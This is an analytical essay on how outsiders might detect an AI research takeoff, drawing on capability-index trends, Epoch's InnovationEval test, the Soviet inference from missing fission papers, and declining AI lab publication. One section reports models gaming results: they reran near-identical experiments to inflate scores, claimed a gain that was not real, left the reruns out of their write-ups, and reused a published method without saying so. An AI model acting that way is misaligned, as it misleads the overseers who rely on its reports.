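Outsiders have detected one real acceleration with the index. Using scores up to December 2025, Epoch found that progress had sped up around April 2024, from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. It was fairly confident that a change had occurred but much less sure of its size and date, with 90% intervals of 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speedup and March 2023 to August 2024 for when it began.

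Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of capability. On three, the best fit was two separate lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. The fourth measure, built from WeirdML, showed no acceleration. The three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where labs can check answers automatically and so train models more easily. Epoch also had to correct for how often models were released, because more frequent releases can look like faster progress.

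The public pace of AI progress has already doubled once without a takeoff. Epoch linked the doubling to new training methods and to models that use more computing power for each answer. AI agents were too weak in 2024 to have done much of the research. Another doubling would therefore not by itself prove that a takeoff had begun.

The public index showed no second acceleration in the first half of 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 when Anthropic released it in June, half a point above the trend. No model in Epoch's data beat that score before September, and by then the trend had reached 165. New records always come in steps, but a longer release delay may have contributed to this pause, because OpenAI had halted parts of its work on Astra in August and was using a stronger model internally by 1 September.

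The autumn releases roughly caught up with the trend line, which reached 167 in the week of 23 October. Lee scored Astra at 166 and Fable 5.1 at 164. By 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, had Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and behind Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.1's score had apparently risen by two points, presumably because Epoch had added or re-estimated results. Two points is nearly two months of progress, so revisions of this size could easily hide the start of an acceleration or be mistaken for one.

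### The dispute over Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview prompted claims of an acceleration in April 2026, but most outsiders could not test it. Anthropic rated the model on the company's own version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the research group, that version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public scores.

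In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculated that Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's version of Epoch's scale. But Todd also cited an outside estimate that put the model at about 161 on Epoch's public scale, which was roughly on trend. A commenter pointed out that the two results are not independent, because the outside estimate converts Anthropic's scores to Epoch's scale.

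The results differ mostly because they compare the model with different baselines. In February, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 155, about two points below the industry trend. A score of 161 for Mythos Preview in April would be about a point and a half above it. Anthropic would then have gained six points in two months, compared with the five months the industry normally takes, but part of that gain was catching up to the trend. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 about two weeks later, so Mythos Preview was probably not far ahead of other models on this broad measure. It may have been further ahead on long coding tasks, which Todd thought Anthropic's version of the measure weighted more heavily.

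A one-off jump and a lasting change of pace look the same when only one new model lies above the old trend. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview gave a speedup of 1.86 times if the new trend began with Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times if it began with Opus 4.6, only two months before the new model. Todd thought the result was more likely to be a fluke or Anthropic catching up, or to come from an unusually large increase in training compute. The model cost about five times as much to use, which suggested that it was about five times larger. He gave less weight to the possibilities that models were learning general skills for long tasks or that AI was making researchers more productive, and he doubted that the AI available to Anthropic's researchers had helped them enough to explain the jump.

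If a larger model caused the jump, later scores should move back towards the old trend line, because a lab can't make its models five times larger every few months. If progress had sped up, later scores should rise further and further above that line. Some of the evidence since April fits a one-off jump. Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on Anthropic's earlier trend, though it came from a cheaper line of models. Two months later, Fable 5 scored only 1.5 points above the Mythos estimate, a little less than the industry's usual gain.

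Over a longer period, however, Anthropic's progress has sped up. The score of its best public model rose 20 points in the 17 months to November 2025, or about 14 points a year, and another 12.5 in the next six and a half months, or about 23 a year. Using Opus 5 as the endpoint instead of the more expensive Fable 5 reduces the later rate to about 17, so a good part of the apparent speedup may come from Fable 5 being a larger model.

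In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist offered another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The pace of improvement roughly doubled once at each company, in 2024 for OpenAI's models and only in late 2025 for Anthropic's. Anthropic's speedup might therefore have come from a later switch to the same large-scale training for reasoning, rather than from the effect of coding agents on research. This is plausible, and it explains why the industry's pace did not double twice. But the timing alone can't rule out a contribution from AI agents, which were much more capable by the end of 2025. METR's later work with Anthropic's internal data supports the view that the pace changed, which the public industry-wide trend had not made clear.

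### Epoch's test of automated AI research

Outsiders can get closer to the cause by testing whether public models can do AI research. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch test in which a model has to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published. The human method came from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that writes a faulty program may learn only that it failed. The published method also uses the error message, which contains much more information about what went wrong, and trains the model on its own improved predictions.

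Epoch chose two models that had not seen the paper, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. It gave each model 3,000 GPU-hours, or about four months on one AI chip, and no internet access. Each model had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments and analyse the results until it beat a strong existing method or gave up. Epoch then compared each model's improvement with that of the human method.

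On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared results after similar training times. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement, although the model reported one. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, even though their own records noted that this would inflate the results. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only briefly in its write-up, and Sol left them out.

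Newer models came out before Epoch finished, but their training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing the published method, without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method and gave up after several failed experiments. Neither fully matched the human result, nor did models that Epoch gave the paper to. The models evidently still struggled both to come up with new ideas and to implement known ones.

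A success on this test would be strong evidence about the labs. If a released model could reliably invent such methods, its developer must have had that ability for at least the length of the release delay. A failure would be weaker evidence, because labs could still have fully automated their research with stronger, unreleased models. It would only make it less likely that they had done so with the tested models.

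The results were also out of date when Epoch published them, three months after Sol's release. If OpenAI had used Sol internally for three months before the release (an illustrative figure), the results describe what the company had six months before publication. If progress had doubled in speed, those six months would contain as much progress as a year did before.

Labs can also use the same model in better conditions. Their agents can work with internal code, unpublished results and far more computing power, and human researchers can choose the ideas and discard the bad ones. The Decoder reported that Sol, given a fairly vague prompt inside OpenAI, carried out the later stages of a smaller model's training. This does not contradict Epoch's result, because following established methods in a familiar codebase is easier than inventing a new method. But it shows that AI can take over substantial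 parts of the work before it can pass a test of invention, and that could still speed up progress.

A model can score high on benchmarks and still fall short on real work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two that led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in November.

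Epoch plans to expand and repeat InnovationEval, which would give outsiders a trend instead of a single result. Each round will need a discovery the models have not already learned about. The paper used in the first round appeared in January 2026, and by autumn the newest models had apparently memorised it.

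## How missing physics papers pointed to the American bomb project

If AI labs stopped publishing their best research, outsiders might notice the gap. The best-known precedent is from the Second World War, when Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, looked for recent papers on nuclear fission in American journals and found none. He correctly concluded that the United States was secretly working on an atomic bomb. The claim in popular accounts that his letter to Stalin started the Soviet bomb project is much more doubtful.

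### How fission research became secret

Fission, the splitting of an atomic nucleus, releases a large amount of energy. Scientists discovered it in uranium in December 1938, and laboratories in several countries soon published papers on it. Researchers wanted to know whether each split released enough neutrons, the particles that trigger fission, to keep a chain reaction going. If it did, uranium might power reactors or bombs.

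Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, wanted to keep Germany from learning whether fission releases neutrons. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructed his campaign for secrecy from private papers and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University in New York, thought a chain reaction unlikely and answered Szilard's first proposal with "Nuts!" On 2 February 1939, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie) in Paris that bombs might be possible and that physicists might have to stop publishing. He promised to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. No cable had come by March, when Joliot's group published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

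The Columbia physicists had found the same thing. Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay their papers, and leading British physicists offered their support. At the end of March, Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them.

Joliot refused in early April. The official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, attributes the refusal to the publication of a single letter, but Weart found several reasons. A news release had given the French the false impression that Americans had already announced the key result. They also disliked secrecy in principle, worried about losing credit and funding, and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact proposed by two refugees on the fringes of Columbia's physics community.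 On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. Physicists in Britain and Germany then alerted their governments, and both countries began official research.

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany began withholding their fission papers, while those in the United States and the Soviet Union, which were still neutral, went on publishing. The US government left the matter to the physicists. In late April 1940, the most Szilard could get from its uranium committee was a suggestion that physicists censor themselves.

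Szilard had already held back his own paper on reactor design, and that spring several colleagues held back theirs. Fermi withheld a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Louis Turner of Princeton delayed a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element that would also undergo fission. The element was plutonium, which later offered the easiest route to a bomb.

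These private arrangements did not reach everyone. On 15 June 1940, the *Physical Review* printed a letter in which Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley reported making neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step towards plutonium, but they had not seen the connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested its publication. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, had by then begun asking journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before publication. Within a few weeks the committee controlled what American journals printed on the subject. It let some harmless papers through and circulated the sensitive ones privately.

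### What Flyorov noticed

In 1940, Flyorov (also spelled Flerov) and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split spontaneously, without a neutron to trigger them. Most Soviet nuclear research stopped after Germany invaded in June 1941, and Flyorov joined the army. He was pressing for the work to resume even before he noticed that physics papers were missing from the journals. According to the biography *Flerov, Georgii Nikolaevich*, he spoke to scientists in Kazan in December 1941 about the need to study chain reactions.

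Around the start of 1942, while stationed in Voronezh, Flyorov looked through foreign physics journals and found no new work on fission and no response to his own discovery. Fission papers had appeared regularly before the war, so he concluded that the work had become secret and that foreign governments were therefore probably trying to build a bomb.

The lack of response to his own paper was a second clue. Ptak quotes an account in which it helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing a bomb. Ptak also points out that the Soviet Union's 1939 pact with Nazi Germany gave Americans another reason not to respond. Scientists often ignore individual papers, so the silence was much weaker evidence than the disappearance of a whole subject.

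In April 1942 Flyorov wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a nuclear research programme. He also wrote to Igor Kurchatov, who had supervised his early research, and to Sergei Kaftanov, who was responsible for science in the wartime government. That spring he sent Kurchatov a draft article proposing a bomb in which two hemispheres of uranium-235, the rarer type of uranium that splits most readily, came together at high speed.

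### How much the letter mattered

Dyakov and Gurevich (2013), in *Участие в атомном проекте СССР*, a history of the Leningrad institute where Flyorov had worked, date the order for his recall to 5 June 1942 and his return to the institute to 20 August. He was therefore back at work before 28 September 1942, when Stalin signed the directive that restarted uranium research. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров* follows the popular version, a simple sequence of letter, confirmation and action. It has Flyorov writing to Stalin in 1942 and wrongly dates his return from the front to 1943, after spies had confirmed his suspicion.

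It is unclear whether Stalin read the letter. Dyakov and Gurevich report that the fate of the original letters to the government is still unknown, although one reached Kaftanov. The wording is also uncertain, because some published versions of the letters are distorted. Kaftanov recalled that Flyorov's letters were an essential factor in the decision. He was in a good position to know, and he had visited the Berlin laboratory where fission was discovered, so he could follow the argument. But he published his recollections in 1985, more than 40 years later, and people often overestimate the importance of events they took part in.

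Soviet spies had better evidence, and had it sooner. In July 1941 a British government committee code-named Maud reported that a bomb was feasible with about 25 pounds of highly enriched uranium. The historian David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, said in *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018) that a Soviet agent got the report to Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flyorov wrote to Stalin. Holloway said the government did nothing with it. German troops were advancing on Moscow, and the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, suspected that the British material was a trap. Later, news of German work on a bomb reached Stalin by a different route, and the physicist Abram Ioffe drafted the September directive.

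Historians disagree about who persuaded Stalin. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a scholarly review of Holloway's book, gives more credit to Beria, who according to the review first drew Stalin's attention to the American and British plans in early 1942. If so, Stalin may have known about them before Flyorov wrote his letter. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, reviewing the same book for The New York Review of Books in 1995, thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made a difference. A note in the Wilson Center Digital Archive credits both Soviet scientists and intelligence reports with prompting Stalin to act.

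An earlier attempt suggests that a scientist's letter was not usually enough to start a military programme. In February 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* urged the military use of atomic energy, citing research mostly published abroad. According to the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Conclusion on Proposal of Maslov and Spinel*, leading Soviet scientists rejected a related proposal from Maslov's institute in Kharkov as impractical, and no military programme followed. By 1942 there was evidence that other countries were taking the idea seriously. Flyorov supplied some of it, but the spies supplied more, in far greater detail.

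The letters probably helped get Flyorov out of the army and gave Kaftanov an expert's argument for restarting the research. Stalin might well have restarted it without them. The dates don't show whether he would have, because the letter to Stalin, the first government decisions in May and the news of German work all came within a few months of each other.

The missing papers were harder to fake than the spies' reports. Beria feared that British intelligence had planted the reports, but faking a gap in American journals would have required dozens of physicists and editors to cooperate. The two kinds of evidence were also independent, since Flyorov had not seen the intelligence. It is unclear whether anyone in Moscow used one to check the other.

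Even with both, the Soviet government began serious work only in spring 1943, and Holloway estimates that the project employed about 1,000 people or fewer in early 1945. Stalin made it a crash programme after the United States bombed Hiroshima that August. By 1951 it involved more than 600,000 people, many of them miners and builders.

### Whether German physicists noticed

Germany had at least as much reason to watch American physics. Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb* describes Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German uranium project, as envious of America's cyclotrons, machines that could help enrich uranium. Heisenberg later believed that fear of an American bomb had changed the Nazi government's view of nuclear physics. It is much less clear that missing papers contributed to that fear. German physicists were withholding their own fission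 papers, so they may have taken the American silence for routine wartime caution.

Heisenberg did not expect the Americans to build an atomic bomb so soon. He was a prisoner in England when the BBC reported the Hiroshima bombing, and at first he refused to believe that the weapon was atomic. He could not have learned how far the Americans had got just by noticing that their physicists had stopped publishing.

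### When silence is informative

A gap in publication means more when papers were previously common. Suppose papers on a subject appear independently, at an average of two a month. The chance of a six-month gap is then e^(−12), or about six in a million. If the average is one paper every two months, the chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, so the gap could easily be a coincidence.

Three explanations for the missing papers, other than chance and secrecy, fit the evidence poorly. Fission was unlikely to have run out of interesting questions, because research on it was less than two years old when the American papers stopped and physicists did not yet know whether a chain reaction would work. Disrupted post would not explain why one subject was missing from journals that had arrived. Personal reasons for not writing would not explain why rival groups that had raced to publish in 1939 all stopped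 at about the same time.

War work was the best innocent explanation for the missing papers, but it could not easily explain why the American ones stopped so abruptly. Flyorov had seen Soviet physicists abandon fission for more urgent war problems, which stopped most nuclear research there. Military research had begun to draw in American physicists before the United States entered the war in December 1941, but American fission papers had largely disappeared about a year and a half before that date.

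The reader's expertise also mattered. Breit's committee still let some harmless papers through, so someone who only counted articles with "uranium" in the title might have missed the change. An expert could look for the papers that should have come next. For example, after McMillan and Abelson announced neptunium, the obvious next paper was one on plutonium, the element neptunium decays into, but no such paper appeared.

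This evidence strongly supported Flyorov's first inference, that fission research had become secret. His second inference, that the secrecy meant a bomb project, was weaker, as the dates given by Weart and Holloway show.

| Country | When physicists began withholding fission papers | What the government decided |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | September 1939 | To build a bomb, in late summer 1941 |
| Germany | September 1939 | Not to go ahead with a bomb |
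| United States | Mostly from June 1940 | To explore building a bomb, in October 1941 |

American physicists stopped publishing because they feared what Germany might do with their results, more than a year before President Roosevelt approved a major effort to build a bomb. If Flyorov had checked the journals in late 1940 and concluded that such an effort was underway, he would have been wrong, or at least early. German physicists also withheld their papers, yet Germany never made a serious attempt to build a bomb. The missing papers were therefore much stronger evidence of secret research than of a bomb project.

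Flyorov also could not learn methods from the absence of papers, such as that carbon would work in a reactor or that plutonium would work in a bomb. German scientists wrongly concluded from their own measurements that carbon absorbed too many neutrons, so they turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it.

Published papers had been far more useful to Soviet physicists. A paper by Peierls on critical mass, the amount of material needed for a chain reaction, prompted Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton to do their own calculations, and they got about 10 kilograms for a bomb. Stolen documents were even more useful. When Kurchatov read the Maud report in late 1942, he concluded that a bomb was much more feasible than Soviet physicists had thought. Klaus Fuchs, a spy at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium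 bomb.

Flyorov also could not judge the size of the American project or how far it had got, because once the papers had stopped, their number could not fall any further as the project grew. In March 1942, shortly before Flyorov wrote to Stalin, Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, told Roosevelt that he had sped up the work in every way he could since October (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*, Bush 1942). He named only five people, including himself, who had been discussing general policy. Fermi's team did not start the first reactor until that December. Someone who checked the journals every month from then until the first bomb test in July 1945 would have seen almost no change.

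## What falling publication by AI labs reveals

American fission papers mostly disappeared within a few months in 1940, so Flyorov could notice the gap. AI labs have cut back on publishing over about seven years and still publish a lot, so a lack of papers from them is much harder to interpret.

### From open papers to system cards

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, and published a paper on its design. It held back the full model for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, but outside researchers had already built their own copy by August.

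OpenAI still gave many technical details for GPT-3 in 2020, including its size and the mix of its training data, though it sold access instead of releasing the model. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, covered test scores and safety work at length but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training compute, data and training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons.

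Google had good reason to worry about competition. In 2017 its researchers published the Transformer, the design behind most leading language models since. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) says that publishing it gave every rival Google's main advantage at once. Google had a working chatbot in 2021 but did not release it. About 18 months later OpenAI launched ChatGPT on the same architecture and gained 100 million users in two months.

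In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its review of papers. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* summarised the story, in which current and former staff described embargoes of up to six months and bans on some papers. DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed but said it still shared a lot of research. Not all the blocked work involved secret methods. According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, DeepMind also held back papers that made Google's models look weak or exposed flaws in OpenAI's.

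By 2026 this kind of secrecy was normal. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of the largest systems. Anthropic and OpenAI also reportedly sought significant control over what outside evaluators publish because they feared losing trade secrets, according to a Reuters report relayed in October by Stan (2026) in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

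Labs now rely heavily on blog posts and system cards, which are long reports on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. For someone watching for a takeoff, a card can be more useful than a traditional technical paper. The GPT-3 paper explained how the model worked but not when staff had started using it. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview gave the date of wide internal use and estimates of how much progress had sped up. But cards usually omit the training methods and computing power that would help an outsider explain a jump in ability. Most also come out with the model or later, so they don't shorten the release delay. Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after the public first got access to the model in March 2025.

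Companies can also become more open again. On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published some internal measurements of how well its models predict text, according to a report carried by China National Radio. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, where lower is better. Pachocki wrote that models scoring below 0.8 had shown breakthrough abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity. Outsiders could detect an acceleration much sooner if labs published such scores with the date each model first existed.

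### How many papers the labs publish

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It credited each organisation with its share of a paper's authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. *How much of AI labs' research is safety* is a simpler tally of the publications that three labs list on their websites.

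| Lab | Author-adjusted papers, January 2020 to March 2025 | Average per year | Items on the lab's own site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, including DeepMind | 969 | 185 | 233 (DeepMind only, from 2023) |
| Microsoft | 369 | 70 | Not counted |
| Meta | 64 | 12 | Not counted |
| OpenAI | 64 | 12 | 59 (2016 to 2025) |
| Anthropic | 62 | 12 | 86 (2021 to 2025) |

The two counts differ widely because they use different dates, sources and definitions of a publication. For example, the first includes research blog posts from OpenAI and Anthropic but leaves out system cards. If a lab moved its technical findings from papers into system cards, the first count would therefore overstate the fall in what the lab disclosed.

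Strauss and colleagues found that output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. That fits the reports of tighter review. But output also fell at Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington, which had no commercial models to protect. Some of the drop may come from how papers were counted. The database might not yet have listed all of 2024's papers, or authors might have used the search terms less, which included "GPT", "BERT" and "transformer".

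The counts for individual labs have other gaps. The database contained no Anthropic papers, so the researchers collected those from the company's website. They did not do the same for Meta and probably undercounted its papers. They also missed the main version of an OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, which described the training method that led to ChatGPT. And when a lab's employees leave for a start-up, their later papers no longer count towards the lab's total, even if the lab's publication policy hasn't changed.

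Conference papers give a longer history but are harder to interpret. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of industry-funded papers at top AI conferences declined after 2020, but cautions that researchers were also posting more preprints. The field has also grown. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) counts 1,206 papers at five leading conferences in 2014 and 12,026 in 2024, so a lab that published the same number in both years would have seen its share fall by 90%.

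Most labs publish too few papers for a fall in the annual count to reveal much. If papers appear independently at a steady average rate, the yearly total typically varies by about the square root of that average. OpenAI's 12 papers a year would vary by three or four, so a one-third fall, to eight, could easily be chance. Google's 185 would vary by about 14, so a one-third fall, to 123, would need an explanation other than chance.

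Neither count breaks down by topic the research on making models more capable, so an outsider couldn't use either one to notice that papers on a particular method had stopped appearing. Strauss and colleagues did sort the safety papers by topic, and found rapid growth in work on testing models and on alignment (getting models to behave as intended).

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure more directly, giving companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose. In the December 2025 edition, 34 of these concern the resources used to build a model, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use and effects. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies. Their average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37.

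| Company | Score in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM (highest) | 95 | Up |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | New |
| xAI (joint lowest) | 14 | New |

The fall in the average score exaggerates how much companies cut back on disclosure. According to Stanford CRFM's summary of the project's results, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the team changed the indicators and made several stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report on themselves also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025. Companies that fill in their own reports tend to score higher, but the team had to compile the information for some companies itself, including Anthropic.

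Some companies did disclose less than before, however. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Google, OpenAI and xAI all scored zero on a group of indicators that includes a model's size and architecture.

Two indicators would help detect a takeoff. One covers the total computing power used to build a model, including experiments, and the other covers how a company divides computing power among its teams. A lab that gave much more of its computing power to automated research might have to disclose that under these indicators. But Wan and colleagues found that training compute is among the subjects companies disclose least about. None of the 100 indicators covers when staff first used a model or how much of the lab's research is done by AI, so a company could score 100 and still conceal a takeoff.

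### Why the overall decline is weak evidence

The number of papers from AI labs has fallen gradually, unlike the number of fission papers, and Google is the only frontier lab that published enough for a drop to stand out. The decline also has plenty of innocent explanations.

Commercial rivalry is probably the main reason labs publish less, since Google's experience with the Transformer showed how expensive openness could be. Labs also risk lawsuits, and a detailed list of training data could help future plaintiffs. Strauss and colleagues counted nearly 30 copyright cases against AI developers by spring 2025, and Anthropic later settled one for $1.5 billion. Labs also fear misuse, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. Stix and colleagues add that companies might share less about their best systems to avoid provoking rivals into racing faster.

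All these reasons would apply even without a takeoff, and most of them shaped labs' policies before AI agents could do much research. Suppose the chance that publication keeps falling is 95% if a takeoff is under way and 90% if not (figures invented for illustration). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.06, so an observer who initially put the probability of a takeoff at 10% should raise it to about 10.5% after seeing the decline continue.

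The ratio could even be below 1, because AI that speeds up research also makes papers quicker to write, and a lab short of money might want to advertise its results. OpenAI publicised its Navier–Stokes proof but did not disclose the methods that produced it, and anyone who measured openness by counting papers would count the proof as a sign of openness.

### Narrower gaps that could mean more

Outsiders could learn more when several labs stop publishing on a topic at once than when one lab does. If three labs each average four papers a year on some training method, the chance that a given lab publishes nothing for six months is e^(−2), or about 14%. The chance that all three publish nothing is e^(−6), or about 0.25%, if they act independently. But someone watching 200 such topics should expect a coincidence like this about once a year. An observer can guard against that by choosing the topics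 in advance, and can check whether a topic has simply gone out of fashion by seeing if universities still publish on it.

Reasoning models provide a partial test. In May 2023, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* showed the value of checking each step of a model's mathematical working instead of only its final answer. The company then published little on how to train models to reason until September 2024, when it released o1, its first reasoning model, without explaining the training method in detail. An outsider who noticed the gap could have guessed correctly that OpenAI was doing important work in secret. Reasoning models did speed up public progress, but no takeoff followed, so the silence, as with fission, was better evidence of secret research than of its consequences.

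What labs stop publishing matters as well as how long they stop. Labs have published tests of whether AI agents can do machine-learning research, such as OpenAI's MLE-bench in 2024 and PaperBench in 2025. If several labs stopped publishing results on such tests while still reporting other abilities, that would be more suspicious than silence about model architecture, which they have kept secret for years. They might only be hiding a commercial lead in coding agents, but this pattern would probably still be much more likely if a rapid takeoff were under way than if it were not.

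Another possible signal is that named researchers stop publishing. Suppose a lab has 100 researchers who each average two papers a year. By chance alone, about 14 would publish nothing in a given year. If 40 published nothing, something besides chance would almost certainly be involved. An observer would then need to check who had left, become a manager or moved to a product team. Product work is a particularly likely explanation at Google DeepMind, where teams building commercial Gemini products had better access to resources than research teams, according to ITdaily.

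A longer delay between discovery and publication is harder to see, because papers seldom give the date of a discovery. If the newest model a paper tests is a year old, the authors probably did most of the work many months before publication. Sometimes a company later reveals the dates. Stix and colleagues cite OpenAI's Voice Engine, which imitates a person's voice. The company finished it in late 2022, but the public had to wait until early 2024. Fear of impersonation is enough to explain that delay.

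Embargoes and bans also affect publication counts differently. If a lab that publishes ten papers a month starts to hold every paper for six months, it publishes nothing for half a year and then returns to ten a month, so its annual total halves once and recovers. A permanent ban on some papers lowers the total for good. A single low year, like 2024 at Google DeepMind, could result from either policy, even if the pace of research hasn't changed.

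### What open research reveals about hidden methods

Other researchers sometimes publish what a frontier lab has kept secret. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI introduced o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it had trained R1, a reasoning model of similar ability. DeepSeek gave the model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, and rewarded correct solutions. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, published a similar approach at the same time. Mark Chen, a senior researcher at OpenAI, acknowledged that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1.

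Something similar happened in mathematics later that year. OpenAI had given few details of how it reached gold level at the Mathematical Olympiad. DeepSeek then matched that result and published a paper explaining how it had trained one model to check another's proofs. DeepSeek may not have used the same method as OpenAI, but it showed that a published method could reach gold level.

Rediscovery gives outsiders a minimum estimate of what frontier labs can do, since a lab with more chips than DeepSeek can read its paper and presumably do at least as well. The lab may also have found something better that nobody else has thought of, so outsiders can't infer a maximum.

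Outsiders could also test how much secret methods matter by comparing closed models with what published methods achieve using about the same computing power. If published methods can match a closed model, that model probably doesn't depend on a secret breakthrough. If closed models pull steadily further ahead, labs are probably hiding something important. Stanford HAI notes that outsiders can still estimate training compute independently, so a rough comparison is possible.

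Open-weight models lag closed models by four months on average, which suggests that the advantages behind released models don't last long. However, some open-weight developers may be copying abilities from closed models' outputs without rediscovering the methods. The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, and the important methods might stay hidden in those models for the first few months of a takeoff.

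Chinese labs are not fully open either. DeepSeek and Alibaba release models that anyone can download, but they scored 32 and 26 on the transparency index, below Anthropic and Google. Chinese labs could also stop publishing for the same commercial reasons as American labs. That would be a significant loss to outsiders, since China produced 41 of the 100 most-cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021.

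Universities can't easily replace the missing papers, because much academic work on AI tests old models. *Frontier Lag* (2026) found that papers from early 2026 most often used GPT-4o, released in May 2024, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, as their main models. Academics still invent training methods, including some that labs may adopt. But a reader who relied on published tests of AI would be two or three years out of date.

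Frontier labs still publish on safety. Strauss and colleagues found that safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' generative AI papers, compared with 12% at the universities. This suggests that labs publish little about training because they are choosing what to share, not simply because their staff are too busy to write papers. Safety papers can also reveal something about unreleased models, though many use small or older ones.

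If a lab suddenly stopped publishing safety research too, outsiders should pay more attention than they would if it withheld another architecture paper. Safety research helps a lab's reputation and usually gives away few commercial secrets, so there are fewer ordinary reasons to withhold it. Budget cuts, a departing team or legal advice could still explain why the lab stopped.

### Papers written with AI

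AI is making paper counts a less reliable measure of research effort. Liang et al. (2025) used changes in word frequencies to estimate how much of the text AI had modified in 1.1 million papers and preprints from January 2020 to September 2024. The share reached an estimated 22% in computer science and has probably risen since, though much of this could be editing by researchers who did the work themselves.

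AI can also produce whole papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* reports a test in which researchers submitted three AI-generated papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, with the organisers' cooperation. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from AI but not which ones. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and the researchers withdrew all three after the review.

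A lab with such a system could withhold all its best work and still keep its annual count of papers steady by publishing dozens of competent minor ones with little effort. An outsider who only counted papers would see no change. Easily produced papers from everyone else would also shrink the lab's share of the field, which could look like growing secrecy.

But when papers take less work to write, a missing one becomes slightly more informative, because a lab can no longer say that writing up a major result would take its staff months. To use that evidence, an observer would have to know which results to expect, as Flyorov did. They could list the questions raised by a lab's last important papers, then check each year whether the lab or anyone else had answered them.

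## What chips, data centres, spending and power use reveal

Training and running leading models takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in buildings that can each use as much electricity as a city. Outsiders can follow the growth of AI computing power fairly closely by photographing those buildings, reading the permits and adding up the chip makers' sales. It is much harder to tell what a lab does with the chips.

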